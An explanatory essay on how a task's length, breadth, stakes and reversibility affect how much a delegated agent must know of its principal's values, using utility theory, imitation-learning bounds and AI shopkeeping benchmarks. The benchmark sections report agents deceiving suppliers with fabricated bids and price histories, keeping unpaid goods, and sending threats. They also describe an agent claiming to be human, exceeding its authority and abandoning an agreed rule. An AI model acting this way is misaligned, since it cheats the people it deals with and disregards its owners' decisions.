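# How task length, breadth, stakes and reversibility affect what a delegated agent must know of its principal's values

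## What do horizon, breadth, stakes and reversibility mean, and what is value knowledge?

In delegation, one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who carries it out on the principal's behalf. The agent may be a human (an assistant, a solicitor, a relative who holds a power of attorney) or an AI system that can send messages, write code and spend money. Either way, the principal has to convey some of what they care about, because almost no instruction settles every choice the agent will face. Law, economics and decision theory each have a long literature on the human case, and AI researchers now face the same problem.

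An agent that renames some files can know almost nothing of its principal's values, while one that runs the principal's affairs for a decade needs to know a good deal about them. A common explanation is that the second task is more "open-ended". That seems right, but the word covers at least four properties of a task: how long it runs, how many areas of life it touches, how much is at stake, and whether anyone can undo what the agent does. These properties often occur together, which makes it easy to credit one with the effects of another. But they can also vary separately, and they probably differ in what they require the agent to know.

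### A hotel booking and four changes to it

A consultant has two days of meetings in Lyon and wants an agent to book a room. This is now an ordinary job for software. Travellers send AI agents to search, compare and book their stays (PYMNTS, *AI Travel Agents Give Hotels a New Guest to Impress*, 2026), and *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports on an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. The consultant's job is smaller. It covers two nights for one person, cancellation is free, and little would be lost if the room were dull.

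Now suppose the consultant has the same meetings every month for three years and leaves all thirty-six bookings to the agent. Each booking is the same as before, but the horizon, meaning the time (or number of steps) from the start of the task to its end, is longer.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses "time horizon" in a different sense, as a measure of difficulty. It is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. METR (2026) explains that this is not how long an AI can work on its own. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share the work. The thirty-six bookings would likewise count as one short task, repeated. For delegation, they still have a horizon of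 three years, because in month thirty the agent may be acting on something the consultant told it in month one.

A check-in is a point at which the principal can see what the agent has done and can correct, redirect or stop it. Tasks with the same horizon can have dozens of check-ins or none. Over the three years of bookings, for example, the consultant sleeps in every room the agent picks and can complain.

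Breadth is the number of separate areas of the principal's life that a task touches. A family's move to Lyon, unlike the trip, touches a job, a school, the family's money and its friendships. Counting areas is partly a judgement call (a child's school could be one area, or two if education and friends are counted separately), so breadth gives only a rough ordering of tasks. The move is also longer, costlier and harder to reverse than the booking, so picking a date for a family dinner is a better example of breadth alone. It takes ten minutes, the stakes are low, and anyone can move the date. Yet it may mean weighing a work deadline against a child's football match and an old friend's only free evening.

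The stakes of a task are the difference in value to the principal between the best and worst results it could have. In the example of the single two-night stay, the stakes go up if a large contract depends on how the consultant performs at nine the next morning. But if every hotel in Lyon would leave the consultant equally fit for the meeting, the stakes of the booking would be small even if the contract were worth millions. This definition is awkward in two ways. It ignores how likely the worst result is, so a remote disaster raises the stakes as much as a probable one. It also measures value to the principal, so an agent can't fully assess the stakes without already knowing something of the principal's values.

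Finally, reversibility is how fully, and with how little expense or effort, someone can undo an action's effects once the principal finds them unwanted. A hotel booking can be partly reversible in different ways. The hotel may refund the full price but charge a fee, or refund only half and charge nothing. Timing also matters, since free cancellation until six the evening before doesn't help a guest who discovers at midnight that there is a nightclub downstairs. An action can be hard to reverse without having high stakes, as when a non-refundable €150 room puts only €150 and a night's sleep at risk. Reversibility also describes single actions better than whole tasks, because an agent can compare rooms all day without lasting effect and then make a non-refundable payment in one step.

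### What counts as value knowledge

Making a good booking mostly takes knowledge of facts such as which rooms are free, what they cost, where the meeting is and whether the street outside is noisy. Value knowledge is the agent's knowledge of what the principal cares about and how the principal trades one thing against another. A principal's preferences are also facts, but they concern how much the principal minds what happens rather than what will happen. Two consultants with the same meetings, salary and list of hotels could still want different rooms. An agent that knew everything about the hotels could not choose for either guest until it learned something about that guest.

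Instructions often make it hard to tell a principal's values from their beliefs about the world. The consultant may ask for "near the station" only because they believe the meeting is near there. If the meeting has moved and the agent books by the station anyway, it has mistaken that belief for a value.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a formal model that separates the two kinds of knowledge. The principal's true preferences are a function $r^*$ that gives every outcome a score. The agent never has $r^*$, only a proxy objective $\hat r$, which is a stated or learned stand-in for everything the principal cares about. The environment $\rho^*$ determines how likely each outcome is under each course of action. The agent learns about $\rho^*$ and then picks the course with the highest expected score under $\hat r$. The model also assumes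 that, once $r^*$ is fixed, the proxy does not depend further on the environment. An agent can therefore know $\rho^*$ perfectly and still have a bad $\hat r$, which learning more about the hotels will not fix.

That assumption is a simplification. A real consultant who says "somewhere quiet" often has particular streets in mind, so the stated preference also gives some information about the hotels. The distinction still holds, because it only requires that we can ask, for any mistake, whether the agent was wrong about the world or about the principal.

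### Extent, precision and confidence

Putting numbers on the booking helps show how value knowledge can be large or small. Hotel A costs €140 a night, is next door to the meeting and is noisy. Hotel B costs €170 a night, is quiet and is a twenty-minute walk away. The consultant would pay €30 a night to avoid the walk and €40 a night for quiet. These two figures are trade-off weights, which decision analysts call scaling constants. A trade-off weight is how much one thing the consultant cares about counts against another, here money. Adding the weight for each hotel's drawback to its rate gives 140 + 40 = €180 for A and 170 + 30 = €200 for B, so the agent should book A.

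The extent of the agent's value knowledge is the number of such trade-offs it knows. There are two here, and there would be four if the consultant also cared about breakfast and about not staying with a particular chain.

Precision is how exactly the agent knows each one. In this case it can get by with very little. B becomes the better choice only if quiet is worth more than €60 a night, so an agent that puts the figure anywhere from nothing to €59 makes the right booking. Now let B drop its price to €152. The switching point falls to €42, and an agent that guesses €45 where the truth is €40 books the wrong hotel. The consultant's values haven't changed at all; the offers have moved closer together. (The wrong booking now costs the consultant only €2 a night, which is a good reason not to lose sleep over it. A fine distinction between two options is often a distinction between two options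 that are about equally good.)

Confidence is how sure the agent is that its beliefs about the principal are true. An agent may have inferred "about €40" from one remark or from thirty past bookings. The estimate can be the same and equally narrow in both cases, but the thirty bookings are much better grounds for relying on it.

It would be convenient to have a single number for all this, and Marklund and colleagues supply one. They count the information that the proxy contains about the true preferences, $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)$, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The quantity is called mutual information, and it sets a floor under the effort of explaining oneself. If the principal encodes their preferences in a message of $k$ bits, and the agent builds its proxy from that message alone, then

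$$k \ge \mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r).$$

If message length can vary with the preferences, the lower bound on the average length is slightly lower, at $I - \log_2(I+1) - \log_2 e$ bits. The correction is small relative to $I$ when $I$ is large. For 1,000 bits of value knowledge, the average message must still be at least about 989 bits long.

In the consultant example, if the agent starts out thinking the price of quiet is equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €128, it needs three bits to place that price within a band €16 wide, because there are eight such bands. Doing the same for an independent weight with the same range, such as the one for the walk, takes three more, so six bits give rough knowledge of two trade-offs. The same six bits could instead place the price of quiet alone within a band €2 wide. A yes-or-no answer that is right only nine times in ten provides about 0.53 of a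 bit, rather than a full bit.

So a total in bits combines extent, precision and confidence without showing how much each contributed. That matters when designing a way to brief an agent, because each is increased differently: extent by raising more topics, precision by asking closer questions about a topic already discussed, and confidence perhaps just by asking the same question again. Bits also count knowledge that wouldn't affect any available choice. In the original choice between two hotels, an agent that already knew how the principal valued the walk in euros only needed to learn whether quiet was worth more than €60. Any further bits about quiet would not have helped with that booking.

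Both the count and the questions depend on what the agent already assumes. A good assistant, or an AI model trained on a great deal of human writing, can guess without being told that people would rather sleep than not. The consultant only has to convey how they differ from what the agent would have assumed.

### Local preferences and a complete account

"For a work trip, I'd pay €40 a night for quiet" is a local preference, meaning one that covers a single area or situation and that the consultant can state without describing the rest of their values. The figure still depends partly on what else the consultant could do with the money, how well they sleep at home, and how much they care about the job. But the consultant has already weighed these things, however roughly, so the agent can use the figure without knowing how they reached it. A complete account of someone's values would include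 the considerations behind such preferences and how the person weighs them. It would rank any outcome against any other, including outcomes the person has never thought about.

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a page on the reference site Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a related contrast between two aims for an AI that "learns what I want". In narrow value learning, the AI learns the subgoals and instrumental values a person is currently pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without adding new ones. In ambitious value learning, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to carry on if the person died tomorrow or even, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want.

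Christiano saw a serious difficulty with the ambitious aim. People are uncertain and inconsistent about how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and about what they want to pursue rather than merely enjoy. In many such cases, Christiano doubted that there is any "unified notion" of what a person wants. If so, a complete account has a more basic problem than its length, because part of what the agent would need to learn does not yet exist.

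The narrow aim has an obvious weakness too, which the same page concedes. A sufficiently clever machine will make long-term plans much better than human ones, and people will want to use them, so an AI that only helps with subgoals its user already has may leave the main problem unsolved. Christiano's reply was that narrow learning goes further than it seems to. Goals such as staying in control of one's AI systems, gaining resources or coming to understand what one wants are themselves instrumental, and an AI might learn them robustly without settling any hard question about ultimate ends. It might also learn enough to remove some errors from a person's own deliberation, or simply help people carry out their short-term goals so well that they can form better long-term plans for themselves. Much of this rests on the AI's being able to go on asking. (At the other extreme, one well-known argument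 in AI safety holds that no wish is safe to delegate without the whole of human morality behind it.)

### How AI researchers have grouped the four

Christiano's ambitious pole combines at least three things: outcomes far in the future, a scope as wide as a whole life or civilisation, and a principal who is no longer there to ask. A task can easily have some of these without the others, so grouping them is misleading as a guide to what a given task demands, though it does no harm when naming two research programmes. A bequest that pays a gardener to keep one grave tidy for a century has a very long horizon and an absent principal, but the task is very narrow. The family dinner is broad, but it takes ten minutes and everyone concerned is in the next room.

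One can also rank narrow methods by the range of situations in which they give sensible results. A system that works out what food someone likes is near the bottom, and one that works out their life goals and helps achieve them, in both the short and the long term, is near the top. This is close to a scale of breadth, but the upper end also involves time horizon. The ranking also leaves out feedback, which varies independently of scope. An AI might keep receiving corrections or receive none, whether it tries to learn all of a person's values or only a few. An AI that acts for centuries on narrow knowledge needs corrections, since people's instrumental values will change in the meantime. The combination of a long horizon and too few check-ins makes its position precarious.

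Attempts to classify agents also combine length with breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity covers both the number of steps in a plan and the number of criteria the agent must balance, and ranks them on a single scale. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, ranks low because it pursues one aim through a complicated sequence of moves. A Waymo self-driving car ranks two levels higher because it balances safety, speed and comfort. A car ride can be shorter than a game of Go, so the car's higher rank reflects more trade-offs rather than a longer task, but the single scale doesn't show this difference.

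Stakes and reversibility both fall under efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its surroundings are and how easily they can be reset. Generality differs from breadth because it describes how many kinds of work an agent can do, and a very general agent may still do only narrow tasks.

A more recent scheme from Google DeepMind separates these dimensions much better. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Duration is the same as horizon. Criticality, which covers the importance of the task and the severity of failure, is close to stakes. Reversibility has the same meaning as here, with drafting an email as an example of a reversible action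 and sending it as an example of an irreversible one.

Breadth has no entry. The nearest is perhaps contextuality, which concerns how much background information the agent must have and how sensitive that information is, but most of this would be knowledge of facts. Subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference, bears most directly on value knowledge. Their example is the design of a compelling logo. A logo can be a short job in a single area of life, with little at stake and every draft disposable, yet the designer may still need to learn a lot about the client's taste. A task can evidently require a lot of value knowledge while scoring low on all four of the properties that "open-ended" covers.

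Even Tomašev and colleagues merge the categories again when they apply them. In their discussion of permissions, "low-stakes" tasks are those with both low criticality and high reversibility. They also use "open-ended" both for research whose results are hard to verify and for delegation in which the agent has authority to break up an objective and pursue its own sub-goals. The principal grants that authority, so the consultant could grant it for a two-night booking or withhold it for a family's move.

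### Varying one property at a time

To separate the effects of the four properties, hold three fixed, vary the fourth, and see which measure of value knowledge has to change, if any does. Suppose the best and worst hotels in Lyon differ by €100 in value to the consultant. One booking then has stakes of €100, but thirty-six monthly bookings have stakes of €3,600, so comparing the two varies both horizon and stakes. A fair test of horizon would compare the thirty-six bookings with a single booking that has stakes of €3,600, or reduce the stakes of each monthly booking to a little under €3 to keep the total at €100.

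Reversibility and stakes also need to be separated, because the option to cancel makes the worst result less bad, so removing it seems to raise the stakes. One can measure stakes by what would happen if nobody corrected the agent, and treat the chance of correction as part of reversibility. The price should also be held constant, although in practice hotels charge less for rooms with no refund. So should check-ins with the principal, the agent's abilities and its range of options, because a change in any of them could change what the agent needs to know even if the task looked the same.

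With those fixed, only a few results are possible. The agent may need to know a trade-off it could previously ignore, in which case extent has gone up. It may need a more precise figure for a trade-off it already knew, or better grounds for trusting that figure. Or an agent with only the knowledge that was enough for the first booking may do just as well on the altered one, in which case the property has added nothing to what the agent must know of its principal's values, even if it makes the task seem more open-ended.

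## Does a longer task need more value knowledge?

The simplest reason to think a longer task needs more value knowledge is that small errors add up. In the Lyon example, the agent that was €5 out on the price of quiet cost the consultant €2 a night, or €4 on one trip and €144 over thirty-six. The losses add up because the wrong weight produces the same mistake every month and nothing cancels it out. Answering one more question about quiet is hardly worth the consultant's time for a single trip, but it might be for thirty-six.

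But this effect comes from the higher total stakes. If the total stakes over three years were the same as for a single trip, the loss would again be €4, and the extra question would be no more worthwhile than before.

There are better arguments that a longer task needs more value knowledge. A mistake can cause further mistakes, so that losses grow faster than the task does. Situations that nobody foresaw also arise during a long task, so an agent that knew enough for the first month might not know enough for the thirtieth. Over three years the hotel may close, the client may move across the river, or the consultant may hurt a knee and stop wanting to walk anywhere. People's preferences can also drift without any such event.

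### How errors can compound

The mathematics of compounding errors comes mostly from imitation learning, in which an agent watches an expert perform a task and tries to copy them, without ever seeing a score. This resembles a principal showing an assistant how they like a job done without giving the reasons.

Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong action at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the expert's demonstrations covered. Its first mistake may put it in a situation where it has no example to copy, and it could then get every remaining step wrong. If each step is worth one point, a mistake at the first of ten steps loses up to ten points and a mistake at the last loses one. The expected loss is then at most 0.001 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.055 points. For a hundred steps, the same calculation gives 5.05 points, so a task ten times as long can have an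 expected loss about ninety-two times as large.

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that this growth with the square of the number of steps can occur even in a problem with only three situations. If it were the general rule, long tasks would need far more precise knowledge. To keep the loss over a hundred steps to 0.055 points, the agent's error rate would have to fall to about one in 92,000.

### One rule for every step, or a rule for each

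Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the general rule is much less demanding. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in the task. A policy specifies what to do in every situation, and $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies among which the agent must find the expert's. The agent sees $n$ demonstrations, each a full run of the task. A run earns a total payoff between 0 and $R$, however many steps it has. The loss is the expert's expected payoff minus the imitator's.

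The range $R$ corresponds closely to stakes, so fixing $R$ while $H$ changes compares long and short tasks at equal stakes. For an expert who never acts at random, and a single policy that serves every step, the bound is

$$\text{loss} \lesssim \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $H$ does not appear in it.

The reason is easiest to see if the candidates never act at random either. If a candidate would depart from the expert's choices somewhere in one run out of ten, each demonstration has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, whether the run has ten steps or a thousand. The chance that it matches the expert in 200 demonstrations is $0.9^{200}$, about seven in ten billion, so even among a million such candidates, the chance that any matches them all is below one in a thousand. The agent picks from the remaining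 candidates, and its choice will almost certainly match the expert from start to finish in at least nine runs out of ten. In each of the other runs, it can lose at most $R$.

The older analysis counted wrong steps and assumed the worst outcome after each one, which produced the extra factor of $H$. Foster and colleagues instead count whole runs that go wrong. Their main theorem covers agents that learn by minimising logarithmic loss, a penalty that is larger when the agent gave the expert's actual choice a lower probability. Developers train language models with the same loss.

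Things change if every step needs its own rule and learning one rule reveals nothing about the next. Writing $\Pi_h$ for the candidates at step $h$, the bound becomes

$$\text{loss} \lesssim \frac{H R\,\log\left(\max_h|\Pi_h|\right)}{n}.$$

To put numbers on this, take a million candidate policies, let $R = 1$, aim for a loss of 0.1 and ignore the constants. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the agent needs 13.8 / 0.1 = 138 demonstrations. It needs 138 for a task of ten steps and 138 for a task of a thousand. If each step has its own rule, with a million candidates for each, the agent needs about 1,380 demonstrations for ten steps and 138,000 for a thousand. (With the constants back in, and a guarantee that holds 95 per cent of the time, the 138 becomes about 1,400, but it is still the same at both lengths.)

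Marklund and colleagues measure information in bits. By that measure, picking one policy out of a million takes about 20 bits, however long the task is. Picking a thousand unrelated rules, each from a million options, takes about 20,000 bits.

When each step can earn up to one point, $R$ rises with $H$, and the loss for a single policy rises in proportion to $H$ rather than to its square. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even with only two candidate policies and an expert available to answer questions. The loss per step stays the same, so the total loss grows because more is at stake, as with the consultant's €144.

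An expert who stays available can help when every step has its own rule. How much they can help depends on the recoverability term $\mu$, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

$$\mu = \max_{x,\,a,\,h}\,\bigl[\,V_h(x) - Q_h(x,a)\,\bigr].$$

Here $V_h(x)$ is the expected payoff from step $h$ onwards if the expert takes over in situation $x$, and $Q_h(x,a)$ is the expected payoff if someone takes action $a$ there and the expert takes over afterwards. For the consultant, $\mu$ is small if a bad hotel only ruins one night's sleep, but close to $R$ if the consultant then loses the contract that all the later trips depended on.

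In a method called DAgger, the agent performs the task itself while the expert says at each step what they would have done. If the agent learns a separate rule for each step, this replaces $R$ with $\mu$ in the bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. If $\mu$ is 0.01, the number of runs needed for a thousand-step task falls from 138,000 to about 1,400. If the agent uses one policy for every step, the expert's comments don't bring this improvement in general.

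Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which they varied the length of a task from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the payoffs so that the expert always averaged at most 1. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. Neither task gets harder as it gets longer, since walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50. The imitator's loss was about the same at every length in Walker2d and fell slightly with length in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

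In two other experiments, performance did worsen as the task got longer. A small language model had to finish a string of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and its loss rose with the number of symbols it had to add. A simulated car that dodged obstacles on the way to a goal also did slightly worse on longer roads. Foster and colleagues attribute both results to the complexity of the policy rather than to length itself. Closing many nested brackets takes a more complicated rule than closing a few, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity increased with length, strongly for the brackets and mildly for the car.

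### What the result assumes

The agent needs 138 demonstrations whether the task has ten steps or a thousand, but each demonstration covers the whole task, so together they contain 1,380 choices at ten steps and 138,000 at a thousand. A consultant who demonstrated three years of bookings 138 times would need 414 years. But one booking hardly affects the next, so the agent can learn from single bookings. Foster and colleagues note that if a run only repeats the same kind of choice, and the total payoff is fixed, the loss should fall as the run gets longer.

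Human principals are also less consistent than the expert in these examples. A consultant may choose the quiet hotel one month and the near one the next for no reason an observer could find. When the expert acts partly at random, the loss shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so the agent in the example needs about 1,380 demonstrations instead of 138. That number still does not depend on $H$ if $R$ is fixed. But if $R$ grows with $H$, the number can grow with the square of $H$, even for a single policy, unless the expert's random choices make little difference to the outcome.

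The candidates must also include the expert's actual policy. If none of them matches it, a factor of $H$ can return to the bound, depending on how one measures the mismatch. No candidate will match if the principal cares about something the agent cannot represent. The bound also applies only when the agent performs the task in the same environment that produced the demonstrations, so it is of little use when a hotel closes if none ever closed in a demonstration. The result therefore addresses the worry about compounding errors much better than the worry about unforeseen situations.

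The theorem is about policies, so applying it to value knowledge is an interpretation. A policy depends on both what someone wants and what they believe about the world, so two people with different values can behave identically, and an imitator could copy either of them without learning which one it had copied. The interpretation works best when the candidates differ only in their trade-off weights, for example when the agent knows all about the hotels and is unsure only how much the consultant would pay for quiet. The logarithm of the number of candidates then measures what the agent has yet to learn about its principal.

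### Running a vending machine for a year

If length alone required more value knowledge, agents on long, narrow tasks should go wrong because they lose track of what their principal wants. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is almost exactly such a task. An AI agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to keep a simulated vending machine, orders stock by email, sets prices and directs a second agent that refills the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. Each job is easy, and the owner simply wants the highest possible net worth at the end.

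The models of early 2025 were erratic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, against $844 for the one human who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The problem was usually a mistake of fact. The agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived, when a person would have waited until the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and, when it found that the $2 fee was still being charged, reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, too early, and then sent a supplier increasingly furious legal threats, the last of which gave one second's notice.

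A full memory does not seem to explain these breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped, and in one comparison agents with larger memories did worse. Missing knowledge of the owner's values does not explain the breakdowns either. Most owners would object to the threats, but these began with the agent's belief that the goods had never arrived.

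Agents have since become much better at this. The current version of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, is by Andon Labs, the evaluation company where Backlund and Petersson work. It lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and scores only the final bank balance. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to the research group Epoch AI. The objective is a single number, so misunderstanding it is probably not why the agents fall short.

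The recent runs do show failures related to values. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three new models averaged between $9,235 and $14,428, and all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, set a record of $11,182 while fabricating bids from rival suppliers.

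A real owner would presumably give up some profit to avoid cheating people, and the score doesn't account for that trade-off. But an agent could fabricate a bid in one email in the first week. A year gives it more chances to cheat, but it doesn't need to know any more to avoid cheating. It may well know already that people would object. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes models that find ways to justify their misconduct to themselves, which they wouldn't need to do if they had no idea that anyone minded. If that description is right, the problem lies in what the agent pursues, and telling it more about the owner's values may not help much.

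An agent running a real shop made a wider mix of mistakes, including errors of fact, self-knowledge and business sense. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and for a while it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that sells online for $15.

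The discounts look more like a failure of values. Customers talked Claudius into price cuts and free goods, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too ready to grant requests, so that it gave too much weight to pleasing customers and too little to profit. Yet when an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

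So Claudius had the right trade-off spelled out but did not keep to it. Long tasks do create this difficulty, since an agent that books one hotel room does not have to remember its instructions for a month. But the remedy is to make the agent retain and apply the value knowledge it already has, since giving it more would not have fixed the problem.

The report on the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) fits this account fairly well. With newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius could also now always see what it had paid for its stock. Better prompts, which arguably added a little value knowledge, also curbed the discounts. A second AI agent, which Anthropic installed as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts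 fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

The remaining failures mostly happened when Claudius went beyond shopkeeping. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone mentioned a 1958 law that bans onion futures. It offered a staff member $10 an hour to guard the fridge, an offer that was below California's minimum wage and beyond its authority. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, the AI went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to the news site Futurism. Many of these customers were trying to cause trouble, but the shop had still moved from snacks into commodity trading and employment, where an agent needs to know things about its principal that don't come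 up when selling crisps.

### Why long tasks are hard to hand over whole

A survey of ordinary work gives some further evidence that long tasks introduce new kinds of decision. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two Claude models rate 18,796 task descriptions from a US database of occupations. A task counted as fully delegable if an agent, given only the goal and the necessary access, could finish it to the standard of a competent worker. Only 2.4 per cent of the tasks qualified, while another 47.6 per cent were partly delegable. Tasks that take a person about 11.8 minutes were the most likely to be fully delegable.

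They suggest that very short tasks are often moments within a physical or personal activity, which an agent cannot pick out and finish alone. Long tasks bundle several steps, and a single step that needs a human rules out full delegation. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of needing no human, a twenty-step task would be fully delegable only about 36 per cent of the time.

This supports the idea that length matters because longer tasks involve more varied steps, but the evidence is indirect. The models estimated the minutes in the same answer as the rating, so the curve reflects their estimates of long tasks, not the results of delegating them. The results also depend heavily on the model. Sonnet 5.5's ratings put 35.3 per cent of the world's working time in tasks that are at least partly delegable, while Haiku 5.5's put 51.4 per cent there. A blind human rating of 300 tasks agreed closely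 with the models' joint ratings, but one of the two researchers led it, and the reported agreement is on the level of delegation, not the minutes.

Many of the steps that need a human have little to do with values. In office work, the obstacle the models flagged most often was access to systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. A task may also need a licensed person's signature, which an agent cannot provide however much it knows about its principal.

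### Long tasks that become broad

The effect of a task's length on how many trade-offs an agent must know seems to depend on how varied the task can get. Suppose a job can produce ten equally likely kinds of situation, each with its own trade-off. On average, the agent will have met 6.5 of them after ten steps, 9.8 after thirty-six and practically all ten after a hundred, so further steps add practically nothing new. If the job can produce a thousand equally likely kinds, the agent meets an average of about 35 in thirty-six steps and 632 in a thousand steps, with hundreds still unmet.

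Hotel bookings and a simulated vending machine are probably both close to the job with ten kinds of situation. The office shop was more varied because its customers could ask for anything. In a setting like that, the argument from unforeseen situations is sound, and an agent on a longer task does need to know about more trade-offs. But the variety is there from the start, and a longer task just exposes the agent to more of it, so the hardest case could come on the first morning.

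A task can also become more varied without getting longer or changing its stated aim. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. In early December 2026, these businesses included Santa Picked Up, which had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales and lost $503. The aim is profit, as with the vending machine, but an owner who does not care which crisps a machine sells may have strong feelings about making money from funerals.

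Length itself does add one kind of trade-off. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run vending operations, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. An agent that runs a shop for a year therefore has to weigh money now against money later, which a single sale hardly requires. The first Vending-Bench counted unsold stock in the final score, and the best Sonnet run ended with a great deal of stock and less cash. The second version counts only cash. A real owner has to tell the agent, in effect, how much a dollar in March is worth compared with a dollar in December. That may be only one more weight, and a shop that runs for ten years may need no more weights than one that runs for two.

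## Does a task that touches more areas of life need more value knowledge?

An agent scheduling the family dinner could know exactly how a parent feels separately about the work deadline, the child's football match and seeing the old friend, and still not know which evening to pick.

That is the basic reason to think that broader tasks require an agent to have more extensive value knowledge. Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis, can be used to count the extra trade-offs. Their number depends heavily on whether the areas affect one another.

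### A scale for each area, and weights to join them

The theory first gives each area its own scale, with the worst available result at 0 and the best at 1. For the football match, 0 is missing it and 1 is watching all of it. To score seeing only the second half, the parent compares it with a gamble that gives them the whole match with probability $p$ and none of it otherwise. If they have no preference when $p$ is 0.7, the second half scores 0.7.

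The parent can answer this without knowing whether the friend is coming to dinner, if the parent's attitude to such gambles doesn't depend on what happens in other areas. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) explains that this independence allows an analyst to ask about one area at a time. The 0.7 is a local preference, so the agent can use it whatever else happens that evening.

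The simplest way to join the areas is to add them up:

$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,v_i(x_i).$$

Here $v_i$ is the scale for area $i$, and the trade-off weight $w_i$ is the value of going from the worst result to the best in that area with everything else unchanged. The weights sum to 1 so that the best possible evening scores 1 overall.

Questions about football alone cannot reveal the weight for football. Watching the whole match and meeting the deadline both score 1 only because each is the best result in its own area. If the parent came to care twice as much about football, watching the second half would still score 0.7. Finding the weights requires asking about evenings that involve more than one area, such as whether the parent would miss the match to see the friend.

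Braziunas and Boutilier call these global questions because they compare complete outcomes. For $n$ areas, the questions involve up to $2n$ such outcomes, or $n$ if the worst possible outcome is the point of comparison. A broader task also makes each complete outcome longer to describe. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007) note in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* that people have trouble considering more than five or six attributes at a time.

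An easier method works if the areas simply add. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, describe asking how much of one thing would make up for a given amount of another, with all other areas held fixed. The answer gives the ratio of the two areas' weights. The consultant's €40 a night for quiet is one such answer, with money as one of the two areas. If people could price everything in euros, each new area would require one fairly simple question. But Ha and Haddawy point out that a person may be comfortable making trade-offs about cost and reluctant to make them about illness or death. Many people would probably be reluctant to price a friendship too.

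A weight also depends on the options available. Ha and Haddawy suggest that if every flight costs between $500 and $510, the traveller can give cost a weight of zero. The traveller may still care a lot about money in general. Similarly, an agent deciding about the dinner needs to know how much the parent minds the difference that evening would make to their work. Asking "How important is your work to you?" is a poor way to find out.

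### How quickly the number of weights grows

Adding up the values of the results in each area is only correct if the person doesn't care which results occur together. Suppose a coin toss will decide how a family's move to Lyon turns out. In one version, heads brings a good job and a good school, and tails brings a bad job and a bad school. In the other, heads brings the good job with a bad school, and tails brings a bad job with the good school. Both versions give the family an even chance of a good job and an even chance of a good school. If the family prefers one version, the value it places on the whole outcome isn't the sum of separate values for the job and the school.

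The multiplicative form allows for such a preference with one more constant, $k$:

$$1 + k\,u(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + k\,w_i\,v_i(x_i)\bigr), \qquad 1 + k = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + k\,w_i\bigr).$$

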